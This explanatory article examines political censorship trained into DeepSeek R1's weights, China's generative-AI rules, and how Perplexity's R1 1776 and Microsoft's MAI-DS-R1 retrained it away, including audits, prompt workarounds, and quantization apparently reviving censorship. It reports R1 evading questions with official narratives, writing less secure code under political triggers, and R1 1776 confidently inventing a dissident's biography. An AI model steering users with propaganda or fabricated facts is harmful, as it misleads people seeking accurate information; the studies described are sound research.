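# Removing and Adding Political Censorship in DeepSeek R1 and Other Open-Weight Models

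## DeepSeek R1 and the political censorship in its weights

DeepSeek R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It is a reasoning model, meaning it writes out its working before answering. Its behavior depends on 671 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. R1 is called an open-weight model because DeepSeek put these weights online, where anyone with enough hardware can download them, run the model without contacting the company, and change it. OpenAI's GPT-4o, by contrast, is available only as a service.

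R1 rivaled the leading American models of the time at a fraction of their cost, and by late January DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in Apple's App Store. Users soon found that it would not discuss subjects such as the 1989 massacre of protesters around Tiananmen Square and the repression of the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang. DeepSeek's app and website have a filter that deletes answers. Separately, the model's weights contain censorship that tends to make it refuse questions about Chinese politics or answer them with the government's official line. Only the censorship in the weights is copied along with the model. Other developers have since removed it, tightened it or passed it on to other models.

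### How DeepSeek trained R1

Developers first train a language model on an enormous body of text, which gives it knowledge and fluent language but no consistent way of responding to users. The result is called the base model. Post-training then shapes how the model answers, including what it refuses to do. R1's base model was DeepSeek-V3-Base, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the post-training that followed.

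DeepSeek's engineers began with a few thousand example conversations that showed the model a readable way of reasoning. They then used reinforcement learning, in which the model writes 16 answers to each question, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the answers that beat the group's average more likely. For mathematics and code, the rule can check whether the answer is right. The engineers next fine-tuned the model, which means training it further on a chosen set of examples, usually much smaller than the original training data. The final round of reinforcement learning also covered general conversation, where no simple rule can check an answer, so they used two other models as graders. One was trained on 66,000 pairs of answers to predict which answer in each pair a user would find more helpful. The other was trained to tell "safe" from "unsafe" answers on a set of 106,000 prompts,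 with labels that followed "predefined safety guidelines", and it grades the written reasoning as well as the final answer.

Political rules could plausibly have entered R1 through the safety grader, but this is a guess. DeepSeek sorts the 1,120 questions in its in-house safety tests into discrimination, crime, harmful behavior and ethics, with no category for politics. It also used the graders' scores in only the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final training round.

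Anyone who downloads R1 can continue training it on their own examples, using R1 as the base model.

### The filter on the app and the behavior in the weights

Users could easily see the filter at work. When Meyer (2025) asked the app about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square for *DeepSeek is the hottest new AI chatbot*, it began to type out information about the massacre, then deleted the text and put a stock apology in its place. According to an appendix to *DeepSeek-R1*, software compares the user's question with a list of keywords after each exchange. If it finds a match, it sends the question and answer to another model, DeepSeek-V3, along with eleven content standards, and the service retracts the answer if V3 finds a violation. Most of the standards concern things like violence, privacy or medical advice, but one requires answers to comply with "relevant local policies,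 laws, and regulations".

None of this machinery comes with the download. DeepSeek recommends that companies offering R1 as a service build something similar, but they don't have to, and those that do can write their own standards.

Meyer also tried a version that runs on a laptop, and it answered questions about both Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. That version was a different and much smaller model, which DeepSeek made by distillation, training an existing open-weight model on answers that R1 wrote. Its answers therefore didn't show that R1's censorship was only in the app. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study of R1's censorship, found that the full R1 still censors when it runs privately. DeepSeek's six distilled models censored at most 0.3% of the same questions.

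It is less clear whether every copy of the full model behaves alike. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compares R1 with a set of mostly Western models on 100 questions about subjects sensitive in China. R1's answers diverged from the others in all ten categories of question, but a copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud service did not show this divergence. On 100 questions about American politics, both versions stayed close to the other models. A host can add its own instructions and settings to a model, so the result does not prove that Amazon's copy had different weights. Even so, it suggests that a test of one hosted copy is poor evidence of how another behaves.

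### China's rules for generative AI

Chinese regulation gives developers a reason to train political limits into a model. The main regulation is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since 15 August 2023. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) describes the relevant articles. Article 4 requires generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security or harms the nation's image. Under Article 17, providers of services that can sway public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before they open to the public. Article 21 applies the penalties in existing cybersecurity and data laws to violations.

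The regulator has audited models with a focus on how they handle politically sensitive questions, and in a campaign from April to July 2025 it had several companies strengthen their filtering. According to CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had completed the registration by November 2025.

The Measures name forbidden content but set no pass mark. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, does. China's standards bodies issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November of that year. DeepSeek is on the list of organizations that drafted it. An English version is available as CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026); CSET is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. The standard lists 31 risks in five groups:

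| Group | Risks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Content that violates "socialist core values" | 8 | inciting subversion or separatism; harming the national image; promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred or pornography; spreading false and harmful information |
| Discrimination | 9 | by ethnicity, belief, gender, age or occupation |
| Commercial violations | 5 | infringing intellectual property; disclosing trade secrets |
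| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | defamation; breaches of privacy; harm to health |
| Failure to meet the needs of special services | 2 | grossly inaccurate or useless content in, for example, medicine or finance |

A provider has to build three banks of test questions and draw samples from them. The general bank holds at least 2,000 questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. In a sample of at least 1,000 answers, 90% must be free of all 31 risks. The second bank holds at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample. The third holds at least 500 questions that the model should answer, and the model may refuse no more than 5% of a sample. The provider also may not use a source of training data if more than 5% of it is illegal or "unhealthy" information.

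Two details of the standard fit what researchers later found in R1. The standard tests the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a filter like the one on DeepSeek's app would not help a model pass. The questions a model must answer also have to cover China's political system, ethnic groups, history and "heroic martyrs", so a model that refuses everything about China fails. Its answers must not harm the national image either, and a stock paragraph in the government's own words meets both requirements.

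The fit is only suggestive, because R1 came out three months before the standard. But the requirements were not new. The standard drew on a technical document from February 2024, which CSET describes as already naming more than 30 risks. An earlier text from the same committee, also translated by CSET, has separate sections on testing generated content and testing refusals. All these rules cover services to the public in China, not people elsewhere who download the weights. Those people still get the political training if the developer publishes the same model that it runs in China.

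### Which questions R1 censors

Naseh and colleagues, of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Northeastern University and the censorship-research group GFW Report, published their study of R1 in May 2025. They first had to distinguish political censorship from ordinary safety refusals. All major models refuse some requests, such as instructions for building a bomb, and a question about China can be dangerous in the same way. The one existing collection of prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party had 1,156 entries, and OpenAI's o3-mini-high also refused about 83% of them, so a test with that collection would have counted safety refusals as political censorship. The researchers looked for local censorship, where R1 refuses to answer or distorts its answer while comparable models from other developers answer normally.

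The researchers took their topics from China Digital Times, a site that archives articles deleted from the Chinese internet. They used 1,965 such articles to derive 96 categories, including individuals, historical events and broader themes. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions on these categories, and the researchers found many more by searching two public collections of posts from Twitter and Reddit, each with about 85 million entries. They then put every question to three models from American companies and dropped those that any of the models treated as unsafe. They put the rest to R1 and kept only the questions it censored. This left 10,030 questions, all in English, nearly nine tenths of them from social media.

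R1 censors 100% of the 10,030 questions because the researchers selected only questions that it censors. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often R1 censors answers in ordinary use, or even on ordinary questions about China. The set is useful for studying how R1 censors and for testing whether another model, or an altered R1, responds differently to the same questions.

R1 refused outright in only 2.7% of the cases. In the other 97.3%, it gave a stock answer with a positive account of China. When asked for the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement, it replied that Taiwan has been an inalienable part of China since ancient times and that reunification is certain. This is narrative steering, in which the model replies without addressing the question. Someone who knows little about Taiwan might not notice that anything is missing, whereas a refusal would at least show them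 that there is something to look up elsewhere.

In both kinds of case, R1 also left its reasoning section empty and went straight to the finished text. Researchers call this thought suppression. It is useful to people who want to change the model because it distinguishes censored answers from those R1 reasoned its way to.

To compare subjects fairly, the researchers had GPT-4.1 write 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories, or 2,880 questions, and this time did not select them by R1's reaction. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90% of questions in 86. The lowest rates were 67% for the Great Leap Forward, 73% for a category on smog and the Lei Yang case, and 77% for the Dalai Lama. These figures measure how often R1 censors, but only on subjects that Chinese censors had already marked out.

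R1 censors less in some languages than in others. When the researchers translated the 10,030 questions, R1 censored 99.6% in Chinese, 81.3% in Korean and 61.2% in Farsi. They suggest that DeepSeek may have emphasized some languages more than others in training. The English rate of 100% isn't a fair comparison, because the questions were selected by testing R1 in English, and some drop would appear in any second round of testing. But that effect is too small to explain the gap between Chinese and Farsi.

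R1's censorship also depends on the form of the request. The researchers asked R1 to summarize or translate 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects and English versions of the deleted articles. They found no censorship in either task. So R1 can restate facts that it withholds when a user asks about them directly. The trained behavior seems to apply to questions, and the model still has the knowledge to answer them. This is some reason to expect that a developer could remove the behavior without teaching the model Chinese history.

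Two related models were much more open. DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, comes from the same base model as R1. It gave stock answers to 12.9% of the 10,030 questions and refused 0.5%. This suggests that much of the censorship came from R1's own post-training, although the questions were chosen because R1 failed on them, so any other model would look better by comparison. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Chinese company Alibaba, clearly refused only 13 of the questions, compared with about 270 for R1. These counts cover only refusals, not stock answers. QwQ was considerably stricter on Alibaba's own website.

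### R1 beside other models

A study of one model cannot show whether R1 is typical. Pan and Xu, political scientists at Stanford and Princeton, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to four Chinese and five American models, asking each model every question 100 times. They had compiled the questions in June 2023, well before R1 existed, from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events that Chinese censors had suppressed on social media.

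In Chinese, DeepSeek's model refused about 36% of the time. The other Chinese models ranged from 10% for ChatGLM to 60% for BaiChuan, and no American model refused more than 2.8% of the time. DeepSeek had the highest share of completely inaccurate answers, about 22%, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. Some of these answers disputed the question, and others left out the main point. A few were made up. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

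Pan and Xu's 36% refusal rate for DeepSeek is a share of all answers, while the 2.7% in *R1dacted* is a share of censored answers, so the two can't be compared directly. Pan and Xu also reached the models through the companies' own APIs, where a provider can block an answer before it arrives, so their figures describe DeepSeek's service as a whole, of which the weights are only one part.

Pan and Xu tested two explanations other than regulation for the gap between Chinese and American models. The first was that decades of censorship have removed material from the Chinese text used for training. In that case the models should behave much better in English, but although they refused less in English, the difference was small compared with the gap between the two groups. The second was that Chinese companies have weaker technology or different customers. The gap should then persist on harmless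 subjects, but it mostly closed on 30 less sensitive questions. Regulation is therefore the most likely cause, though Pan and Xu say their data cannot prove it.

Training text does have some effect of its own. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, reported on research in which the American models GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English. A model can pick up an official slant without being trained to censor, and removing its refusals would not necessarily remove the slant.

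In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (September 2026), Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. Each request had three versions, set in China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, that differed only in the names of the cities and the government. Four Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, refused 86.1% of the requests about China, 24.0% of the foreign ones and 28.5% of the invented ones. A generally cautious model would have treated all three alike. Kimi, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, gave a full plan for organizing a petition in a Canadian city but declined to help with one in Chinese cities.

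The same experiment compared how the models handled criticism and organization. Political scientists who study the Chinese internet have found that censors tolerate a good deal of complaint and are strictest about anything that could bring people together. The models showed a similar pattern. They refused 32.6% of requests that only expressed an opinion and 59.7% of those that would help people act together. Even for pro-government requests, refusals rose from 23.6% to 53.7% when the request involved mobilizing others. But the models were less selective than the censors in those studies. They refused 42% of requests that criticized the government without organizing anyone, even though three of the four models could nearly always tell criticism from mobilization when the researchers asked them to classify the requests.

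In Chinese, the effect of collective action was about the same, but the gap between China and other countries was much smaller. Part of the change was that 23% of the Chinese answers, compared with 2% of the English ones, fell between refusing and helping, for example by pointing the user to official channels. Counting refusals misses these answers, much as it would miss most of R1's stock answers.

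Some results do not fit a simple contrast between Chinese and American models. The four American models also refused more requests about China (22.9%) than about the foreign democracy (none). On overtly harmful political requests, the Chinese models' extra political caution was within the range of chance, and it disappeared when Liu and colleagues removed two permissive American models from the sample. The experiments also cannot separate the effects of the weights from those of hosting, because the researchers counted blocks by a provider's filter as refusals. They are strong evidence of which requests Chinese services refuse, but weaker evidence of what censorship is in the downloadable weights.

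### Security flaws in R1's code

All these tests concern political requests. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) examines whether the training also affects non-political work. CrowdStrike, an American cybersecurity company, ran the full R1 from the raw weights, so DeepSeek's filters could not interfere. Its researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and varied only the instruction that precedes them. In the plain version, R1 is an assistant that generates code. In the others, it generates code for a client, such as a financial institution, often one with a political association, such as "based in Tibet" or "run by Uyghurs". R1 attempted each task five times under each of the 121 versions of the instruction, producing 30,250 programs.

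Serious security flaws appeared in 19% of the programs R1 wrote from the plain instruction, and in 27.2% when the instruction gave the client as an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or about eight percentage points.

The 27.2% figure warrants some caution. Each version of the instruction accounts for 250 programs, so 27.2% means 68 flawed programs, compared with 47 or 48 at the plain instruction's rate. With 120 versions compared against the plain one, chance alone could produce a few sizable gaps. The example also adds two things at once, an industrial control system and Tibet, so the natural comparison would be an industrial control system with no location. CrowdStrike's list of variations implies that its researchers tested this too, but they don't report the rate. They do state that mentions of Falun Gong, the Uyghurs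 or Tibet led to significantly less secure code. Another language model graded the programs, and its accuracy at spotting flawed code was 91% when a person graded 85 of them as a check. Random mistakes at that rate would obscure a real difference rather than create a false one, but the check is too small to show that the mistakes were random.

The refusals are a firmer result. R1 declined to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Unexpectedly, R1 reasoned at length before refusing, sometimes noting that the group was sensitive, and drew up a detailed plan for the program. It then gave a one-line refusal. These refusals differ from thought suppression, where the reasoning is missing, so training R1 always to reason first would not necessarily remove them.

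CrowdStrike does not think DeepSeek set out to produce insecure code. It suggests emergent misalignment as a possible explanation, where training a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes it behave badly in unrelated ways. Political training might have tied words like "Uyghurs" to negative associations, which then affect the code. But CrowdStrike also found the same weakness, often stronger, in code from the distilled 70-billion-parameter version of R1, which censored only 0.15% of the political questions in *R1dacted*. That is odd if the censorship causes the flaws. Perhaps the associations pass to a distilled model more easily than the refusals do, or perhaps the flaws have some other source. Running the same 50 tasks on a copy of R1 without the censorship would directly test whether the censorship is the cause.

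## R1 1776, Perplexity's retrained version

About a month after DeepSeek released R1, the American company Perplexity published a copy retrained to answer the political questions R1 avoids. Perplexity, which runs a search engine that uses language models to write answers, named the model R1 1776 after the year of the American Declaration of Independence. It announced the model on February 18, 2025, in a post that TestingCatalog's *Perplexity AI unlocks R1 1776 for developers with open source release* reproduces. R1 1776 has 671 billion parameters, the same number as R1, and anyone may download it and use it commercially. Perplexity also released a version with 70 billion parameters. The company called its work "decensoring", which means changing a model so that it answers political questions its developer trained it to refuse or to answer with an official line.

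To show why the censorship mattered, Perplexity asked R1 how Taiwan's independence might affect the share price of Nvidia, the American chip company. According to eWeek, R1 made no forecast and restated China's claim to Taiwan. R1 1776 gave a detailed analysis, including the risk that China would retaliate against American firms with export bans, tariffs or cyberattacks. The censorship made R1 less useful even to people with no interest in Chinese politics, so Perplexity had a commercial reason to remove it.

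### How Perplexity retrained R1

Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* quotes the company's account of the first steps. Human experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party is known to censor. Perplexity used the list to build a classifier, a program that could recognize these topics in several languages. It ran the classifier over user prompts and kept those matched to a topic with high confidence. It included only prompts that users had explicitly allowed it to train on, and it dropped any that contained personal information. This left 40,000 prompts, or roughly 130 per topic.

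The classifier selected prompts by subject, so they may include some that R1 would have answered normally. However, The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* describes all 40,000 as prompts that had triggered censored responses.

Perplexity then needed a good answer to each prompt. *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes these as factual answers with written reasoning in R1's usual style. The reasoning was probably important, since R1 normally skips it when it censors an answer. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's parameters so that each word of an example becomes more likely to follow the words before it. An example with full reasoning therefore trains the model to write out its reasoning on prompts where R1 had learned to skip it.

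Finally, Perplexity fine-tuned R1 on the 40,000 pairs of prompts and answers, using Nvidia's NeMo 2.0 training software. That is a small set by the field's standards, as DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples to make its distilled models.

Perplexity has never published the training data. It reported that finding accurate, well-reasoned answers was one of the hardest parts of the project, but The Decoder noted that it did not disclose where the answers and reasoning came from. *R1 1776*, the documentation Perplexity published with the model, covers the aim and the tests but includes no training examples. Jefeng asked for them on the model's discussion page, in *Are you considering open-sourcing the training data?*, and a day later nobody had replied.

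Another language model probably wrote most of the answers, though this is a guess based on the timing. At half an hour per answer, one person would need about ten years of full-time work to write 40,000, and Perplexity finished within a month of R1's release. A model trained on another model's answers can pick up that model's mistakes and opinions, and without the data, nobody outside Perplexity can look for them.

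### Perplexity's own tests

To test R1 1776, Perplexity assembled more than 1,000 prompts on sensitive subjects in several languages. Human annotators and language models judged whether each answer evaded the question or was "overly sanitized". Perplexity did not specify how it divided the judging between them. By this measure, R1 censored about 85% of its answers and R1 1776 none, according to *DeepSeek-R1 Uncensored*. DeepSeek-V3 censored about 73%. Among American models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet censored about 5%, o3-mini about 1% and GPT-4o none.

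The figure for DeepSeek-V3 shows how much such percentages depend on the test. *R1dacted* found that V3 censored about 13% of questions that R1 always censors, which should be a hard set. Perplexity's judges were probably stricter, since they counted evasive answers as well as refusals and official statements. Differences in the questions or in how each group ran the model may also have contributed. The same judges graded R1 and R1 1776 on the same questions, so the drop from 85% to zero is informative, but the 85% does not describe R1 in general.

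Perplexity also checked whether the retraining had damaged R1's other abilities. On tests of general knowledge, reading comprehension and mathematics, the two models' scores differed by a few tenths of a percentage point. The gap was larger on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, where R1 scored 80.96% and R1 1776 scored 79.8%. The competition has 30 problems, so the gap is about a third of one problem.

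The smaller model gave a similar picture. Perplexity's *R1 1776 Distill Llama 70B* compares it with DeepSeek's own distilled 70-billion-parameter model, which is based on Meta's Llama:

| Test | What it measures | DeepSeek's 70B model | Perplexity's 70B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| China Censorship | censored answers | 80.53 | 0.2 |
| AIME 2024 | competition mathematics | 70 | 70 |
| MATH-500 | competition mathematics | 94.5 | 94.8 |
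| MMLU | general knowledge | 88.52 | 88.40 |
| DROP | reading comprehension | 84.55 | 84.83 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 65.2 | 65.05 |

The first number in the table is surprisingly high, because Naseh and colleagues found censorship in only 0.15% of cases when they tested the same DeepSeek model. A stricter definition of censorship could explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it. The two groups may have run the model in different ways. A later audit also found that the model refuses to discuss many Chinese political topics.

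These results are good evidence that a company can train R1 to stop evading political questions without making it worse at mathematics. They are weaker evidence for Perplexity's description of the model as "unbiased, accurate, and factual", because none of the tests checked whether the new political answers were true. An answer could be full of mistakes, or unfair to the Chinese government, and still count as uncensored.

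### The accuracy of the new answers

Naseh and colleagues sent R1 1776 all 10,030 of the questions that R1 censors, through Perplexity's online service, and it censored none of them. This result is more convincing than Perplexity's own because the researchers compiled their questions without using Perplexity's list. The decensoring evidently extended beyond the exact questions in the training data.

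The researchers then compared the accuracy of R1 1776's answers with the original R1's. R1's ordinary replies to these questions are censored, so the researchers changed the prompt to get R1 to answer about 98% of them, without changing its weights. They sampled 600 questions, 200 each from Reddit, Twitter and the questions GPT-4o had written. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3, then read both answers to each question and chose the more accurate one.

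Both judges chose the original R1's answer more often than not, GPT-4.1 on 349 of the 600 questions (58.17%) and o3 on 375 (62.5%). If they had picked at random, each result would fall between about 46% and 54% in 95% of cases, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

One question was about how the work of Qin Yongmin, a Chinese dissident, connected with wider political developments. R1 1776 described him as a former student leader, a key organizer of the 1989 Tiananmen protests, and a co-author of Charter 08, a 2008 manifesto for constitutional democracy. GPT-4.1 marked all of these claims about him as false. It chose R1's answer, which traced Qin's activism to the Democracy Wall movement of the late 1970s, mentioned his role in founding the China Democracy Party, and said he had signed Charter 08, not written it.

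R1 1776 had in effect given Qin the biography of a typical Chinese dissident, built from the best-known events of Chinese dissent. Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation, because DeepSeek R1, the model it was made from, had the right facts. Perhaps Perplexity's training data contained similar errors, or perhaps thousands of examples of confident answers on Chinese politics taught the model to answer confidently even where its knowledge was limited. But this is only one answer to one question, and language models' answers vary between attempts, so R1 1776 might have got it right on another try.

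There are several reasons to be careful with the judges' verdicts:

- The judges worked from memory, without reference works to consult. GPT-4.1's reasons in the Qin case are specific enough for a reader to check, but a model's memory of obscure people and events can be wrong.
- Both judges come from OpenAI and probably share some of the same training data, so their agreement counts for less than that of two independent experts.
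- They had to choose one answer each time. If both answers were nearly perfect, a trivial slip could decide the matter, so the percentages don't show how often either model makes mistakes.
- Language models used as judges can also favor an answer for its length or tone.

The result suggests that R1 1776 is somewhat less accurate on these subjects than R1 when it answers freely. It doesn't show that R1 1776 is less accurate than R1 as most people use it, since a user who asks R1 about Qin is likely to get a stock paragraph. A better test would have people who know modern Chinese history check a sample of answers against sources and count the errors.

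Naseh and colleagues also questioned whether the retraining was worth its cost. Few universities can afford the computing power to train a model of this size, whereas changing a prompt is nearly free. A company serving the public has more reason to retrain, because it wants every user to get an uncensored answer without needing special prompts.

### Political slant

Some critics objected that R1 1776 had only replaced one bias with another. *DeepSeek and R1-1776, Censorship as the New Currency* (2025), a blog post published two days after the release, called the project political posturing and pointed to the name's nationalist associations. On Hugging Face, which hosts the weights, the user c0rnP1ex accused Perplexity of building anti-China propaganda into the model in a post titled *Report*.

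The worry is reasonable even though the model's name is little evidence of how it answers. Perplexity chose its topics because the Chinese government suppresses them, so most of the 40,000 examples probably concern matters that reflect badly on that government. Even if the answers are accurate, training on them could make the model unduly negative whenever China comes up. Perplexity's test would not detect this, because its judges were looking for evasion.

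The nearest thing to evidence is another comparison by Naseh and colleagues. Their reference was o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model they considered relatively unbiased on China. GPT-4.1 judged whether R1 1776's answer or the original R1's freed answer was closer to o3-mini-high's, and chose the original R1's in 69.83% of cases. The researchers suggest that R1 1776 may still be biased or may depart further from neutral answers.

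This is weak evidence of a slant. The comparison measures how far an answer is from o3-mini-high's, but not in which direction, so an answer could be far away because it was hostile to China, was too friendly, contained invented facts like those about Qin, or differed mainly in length or style. An American model is also not a neutral standard, since its training text can give it its own slant.

R1 1776 called Qin "a symbol of resistance against authoritarianism", and its errors made him seem a more prominent opponent of the government than he was. If its errors leaned the same way across hundreds of answers, that would be a real slant. Researchers could test for this by asking R1 1776 matched questions about comparable events in China and elsewhere, changing only the country, much as Liu and colleagues did with requests for help with political activity. If its answers were harsher on China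 than on other governments for the same conduct, that would support the critics.

### The refusals in the 8-bit version

A fixed list of questions can find censorship only on the subjects it covers. In May 2025, the same month *R1dacted* was published, Rager, Wendler and colleagues published *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, which describes an audit that gets the subjects from the model itself. They applied it to the 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776.

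To audit the model, the researchers ask it about "a sensitive topic" and write the opening words of its reasoning, as if it had already begun to list subjects to avoid. The model continues the list, and the researchers keep the first ten entries and discard duplicates. They must then test each new topic, because a model can easily make up entries for such a list. For each test, the model writes six requests for help with the topic and tries to answer them. If it refuses at least half, the topic counts as refused and becomes the starting point for another list.

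The researchers checked the method on Tulu 3, whose developers had published its safety training data. The audit found 83% of the 36 kinds of request that Tulu 3 had learned to refuse. Asking the model directly what it refuses to discuss found 77% with fewer prompts, so the audit added little here. It was much more useful on DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model, where it revealed the Chinese political topics that direct questions missed.

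The researchers ran the audit on two forms of Perplexity's model. One used 16 bits of memory for each parameter, the form in which Perplexity published it. The other used 8 bits, which makes the model cheaper to run. The 8-bit version refused ten groups of political topics:

- national security
- state secrets
- Taiwan, Hong Kong, Tibet and Xinjiang
- international relations
- sensitive historical events
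- human rights
- the Chinese political system
- the COVID-19 pandemic
- censorship
- social controversies

The 16-bit version refused none of the ten. When the researchers asked it to explain Tiananmen Square in 1989, it reasoned about the question and described the protests and the crackdown. The 8-bit version left its reasoning empty and gave the same stock apology as DeepSeek's models. Its list of forbidden subjects included anything that could undermine the core values of socialism, a phrase that closely follows the wording of China's rules for generative AI.

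The 8-bit version also refused requests about weapons, human trafficking, self-harm and other subjects that most developers treat as harmful. Perplexity had aimed its training at politics and had not set out to change these refusals. Microsoft later went further in this area with its own version of R1, which it compared with R1 1776.

Rager and colleagues saw similar refusals on Perplexity's online service. A Perplexity engineer confirmed that the service had been running a quantized version, which censored much more than the version the company had evaluated during development. Perplexity fixed the problem by April 8, 2025, seven weeks after the release. Its published score of zero was accurate for the version it had tested, but its customers were using the quantized version for some of those seven weeks.

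Finding this problem did not require the audit's unusual method. Perplexity would probably have found it by running its own 1,000 prompts on the version it was serving, because Tiananmen Square would be near the top of any list of sensitive subjects.

### Quantization and how it could restore censorship

Quantization means storing a model's parameters with fewer bits so that it needs less memory to run. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model needs about 141 gigabytes of memory, and the full R1 1776 needs about 1,340. At 8 bits, each needs half as much. The parameters become less precise, because 8 bits can represent only 256 different values and quantization rounds each parameter to the nearest one.

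Suppose the values available in the 8-bit format are 0.01 apart, and one parameter in DeepSeek's model is 0.0312. Perplexity's training raises it to 0.0331. The 16-bit format keeps these two numbers distinct, but the 8-bit format rounds both to 0.03, so the parameter has the same value it would have had if Perplexity had never trained the model.

Rounding enlarges some changes instead of erasing them. If another parameter rises by the same amount, from 0.0342 to 0.0361, it crosses the halfway point at 0.035, so its rounded value jumps from 0.03 to 0.04, about five times the change that training made. If the parameters are spread evenly between the available values, about 19% of them will jump this way and the rest will keep their old rounded values. The average change is still about right, but each individual change is either too small or too large.

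*The “uncensored” Perplexity-R1-1776 becomes censored again after quantizing*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, proposes that something like this happened to R1 1776. The original poster guesses that Perplexity's training produced a fragile mechanism for answering, which small numerical errors were enough to break. One reply goes further, arguing that if the training changed the parameters by much less than the rounding step, quantization would undo it. On this account, the training suppressed the censorship without removing it, and rounding allowed it to return.

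Nobody in the discussion tested this hypothesis. The example above is a problem for the stronger form, because rounding preserves the average change even when it erases most of the individual ones. Rounding would destroy the new behavior only if that behavior depended on a fine pattern across many parameters, which is possible. Participants mentioned research in which quantization brought back knowledge that developers had tried to make a model forget, and a 2023 experiment in which researchers built a model whose hidden bad behavior appeared only after quantization.

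Another reply notes that DeepSeek trained R1 itself in an 8-bit format, so quantizing might return the model close to its original state. That could apply to the full R1 1776, but it is a poor explanation for the audited 70-billion-parameter version because that one is built on Llama.

Llama 3.3, which Rager and colleagues also audited, refused none of the ten groups of topics, so the 8-bit version's refusals cannot have come from it. The empty reasoning and stock apology in those refusals are typical of DeepSeek. Perplexity describes its smaller model as distilled from R1 1776, but the refusals most likely come from DeepSeek's own 70-billion-parameter model, which Perplexity would then have trained further.

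Anyone with enough computer memory could test the rounding hypothesis, because both companies have published the weights. They could subtract DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter model from Perplexity's to see how far each parameter moved, then compare those differences with the rounding step to see how many quantization erases. If the hypothesis is right, developers may be able to prevent the problem. One reply suggests that Perplexity's fine-tuning had too little noise. Small random changes to the parameters during training would favor a way of answering that still works when the parameters are slightly off.

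### Why the two studies found different results

*R1dacted*, by Naseh and colleagues, found no censorship in R1 1776 on Perplexity's service, while Rager and colleagues found a good deal of it there, most likely because the two groups tested at different times. Naseh and colleagues do not date their test, but they were still consulting web pages on April 23, 2025, two weeks after the fix. If they tested the service after April 8, the two findings are consistent.

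Model size may also have played a part. The detailed comparison of 8-bit and 16-bit versions used the 70-billion-parameter model, whereas *R1dacted* describes R1 1776 as a retrained version of the full R1. It is unclear which size the service was running when it refused. The project page by Rager and colleagues implies that it was the same quantized model as in their audit, but the paper mentions only "the quantized version". A larger model might tolerate rounding better, though neither study tested this.

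The difference in method matters less. Rager and colleagues counted only refusals, so their audit could miss answers that repeat the official line, which is how R1 usually censors. *R1dacted* counted both kinds of censorship, so it should have found more than the audit did. It also used a fixed set of questions, but Tiananmen Square is the most common historical event in the set, so a service that refused to explain the massacre could not have passed the test all 10,030 times.

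### Availability since the release

Perplexity seems to have stopped offering R1 1776 on its own service. The model was still available in July 2025, when the automation company UiPath's *Release notes* (2025) listed it among the fully supported Perplexity models. In November 2026 the model marketplace OpenRouter's *R1 1776* (2025) page was still online but showed no price, although the site gave prices for several of Perplexity's current models. One of these, Sonar Reasoning Pro, also runs on DeepSeek R1, according to the site. The reseller BazaarLink's *R1 1776* gives May 1, 2026 as the retirement date, but this may only be the day BazaarLink stopped selling access.

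The weights remain available whatever Perplexity decides. Other developers have published at least 12 quantized versions of the full model and 18 of the smaller one on Hugging Face. Featherless, a hosting company, offers the smaller one in an 8-bit format called FP8 and advertises it as free of Chinese censorship (*perplexity-ai/r1-1776-distill-llama-70b*, 2025). Rager and colleagues tested a different 8-bit format, int8, whose values are evenly spaced. FP8 has more of its values near zero, so it may preserve small changes to small parameters that int8 would erase. Their result therefore doesn't settle whether the FP8 copy censors its answers. A customer would have to test it with questions on censored topics such as Tiananmen Square.

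## MAI-DS-R1, Microsoft's version with new safety refusals

In April 2025, two months after Perplexity's R1 1776, Microsoft released its own retrained version of R1, MAI-DS-R1. Like Perplexity, Microsoft trained the model to answer political questions, but in the same round of post-training it also taught the model to refuse more requests for harmful material, such as help with chemical weapons. MAI-DS-R1 is therefore a useful test of whether a developer can reduce political refusals while increasing safety refusals.

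Microsoft's publicity said little about political censorship. GitHub (2025), which Microsoft owns, advertised "access to previously restricted information" without mentioning China. But the documentation Microsoft published with the weights on Hugging Face lists reducing "CCP-aligned restrictions" as one goal, referring to the Chinese Communist Party.

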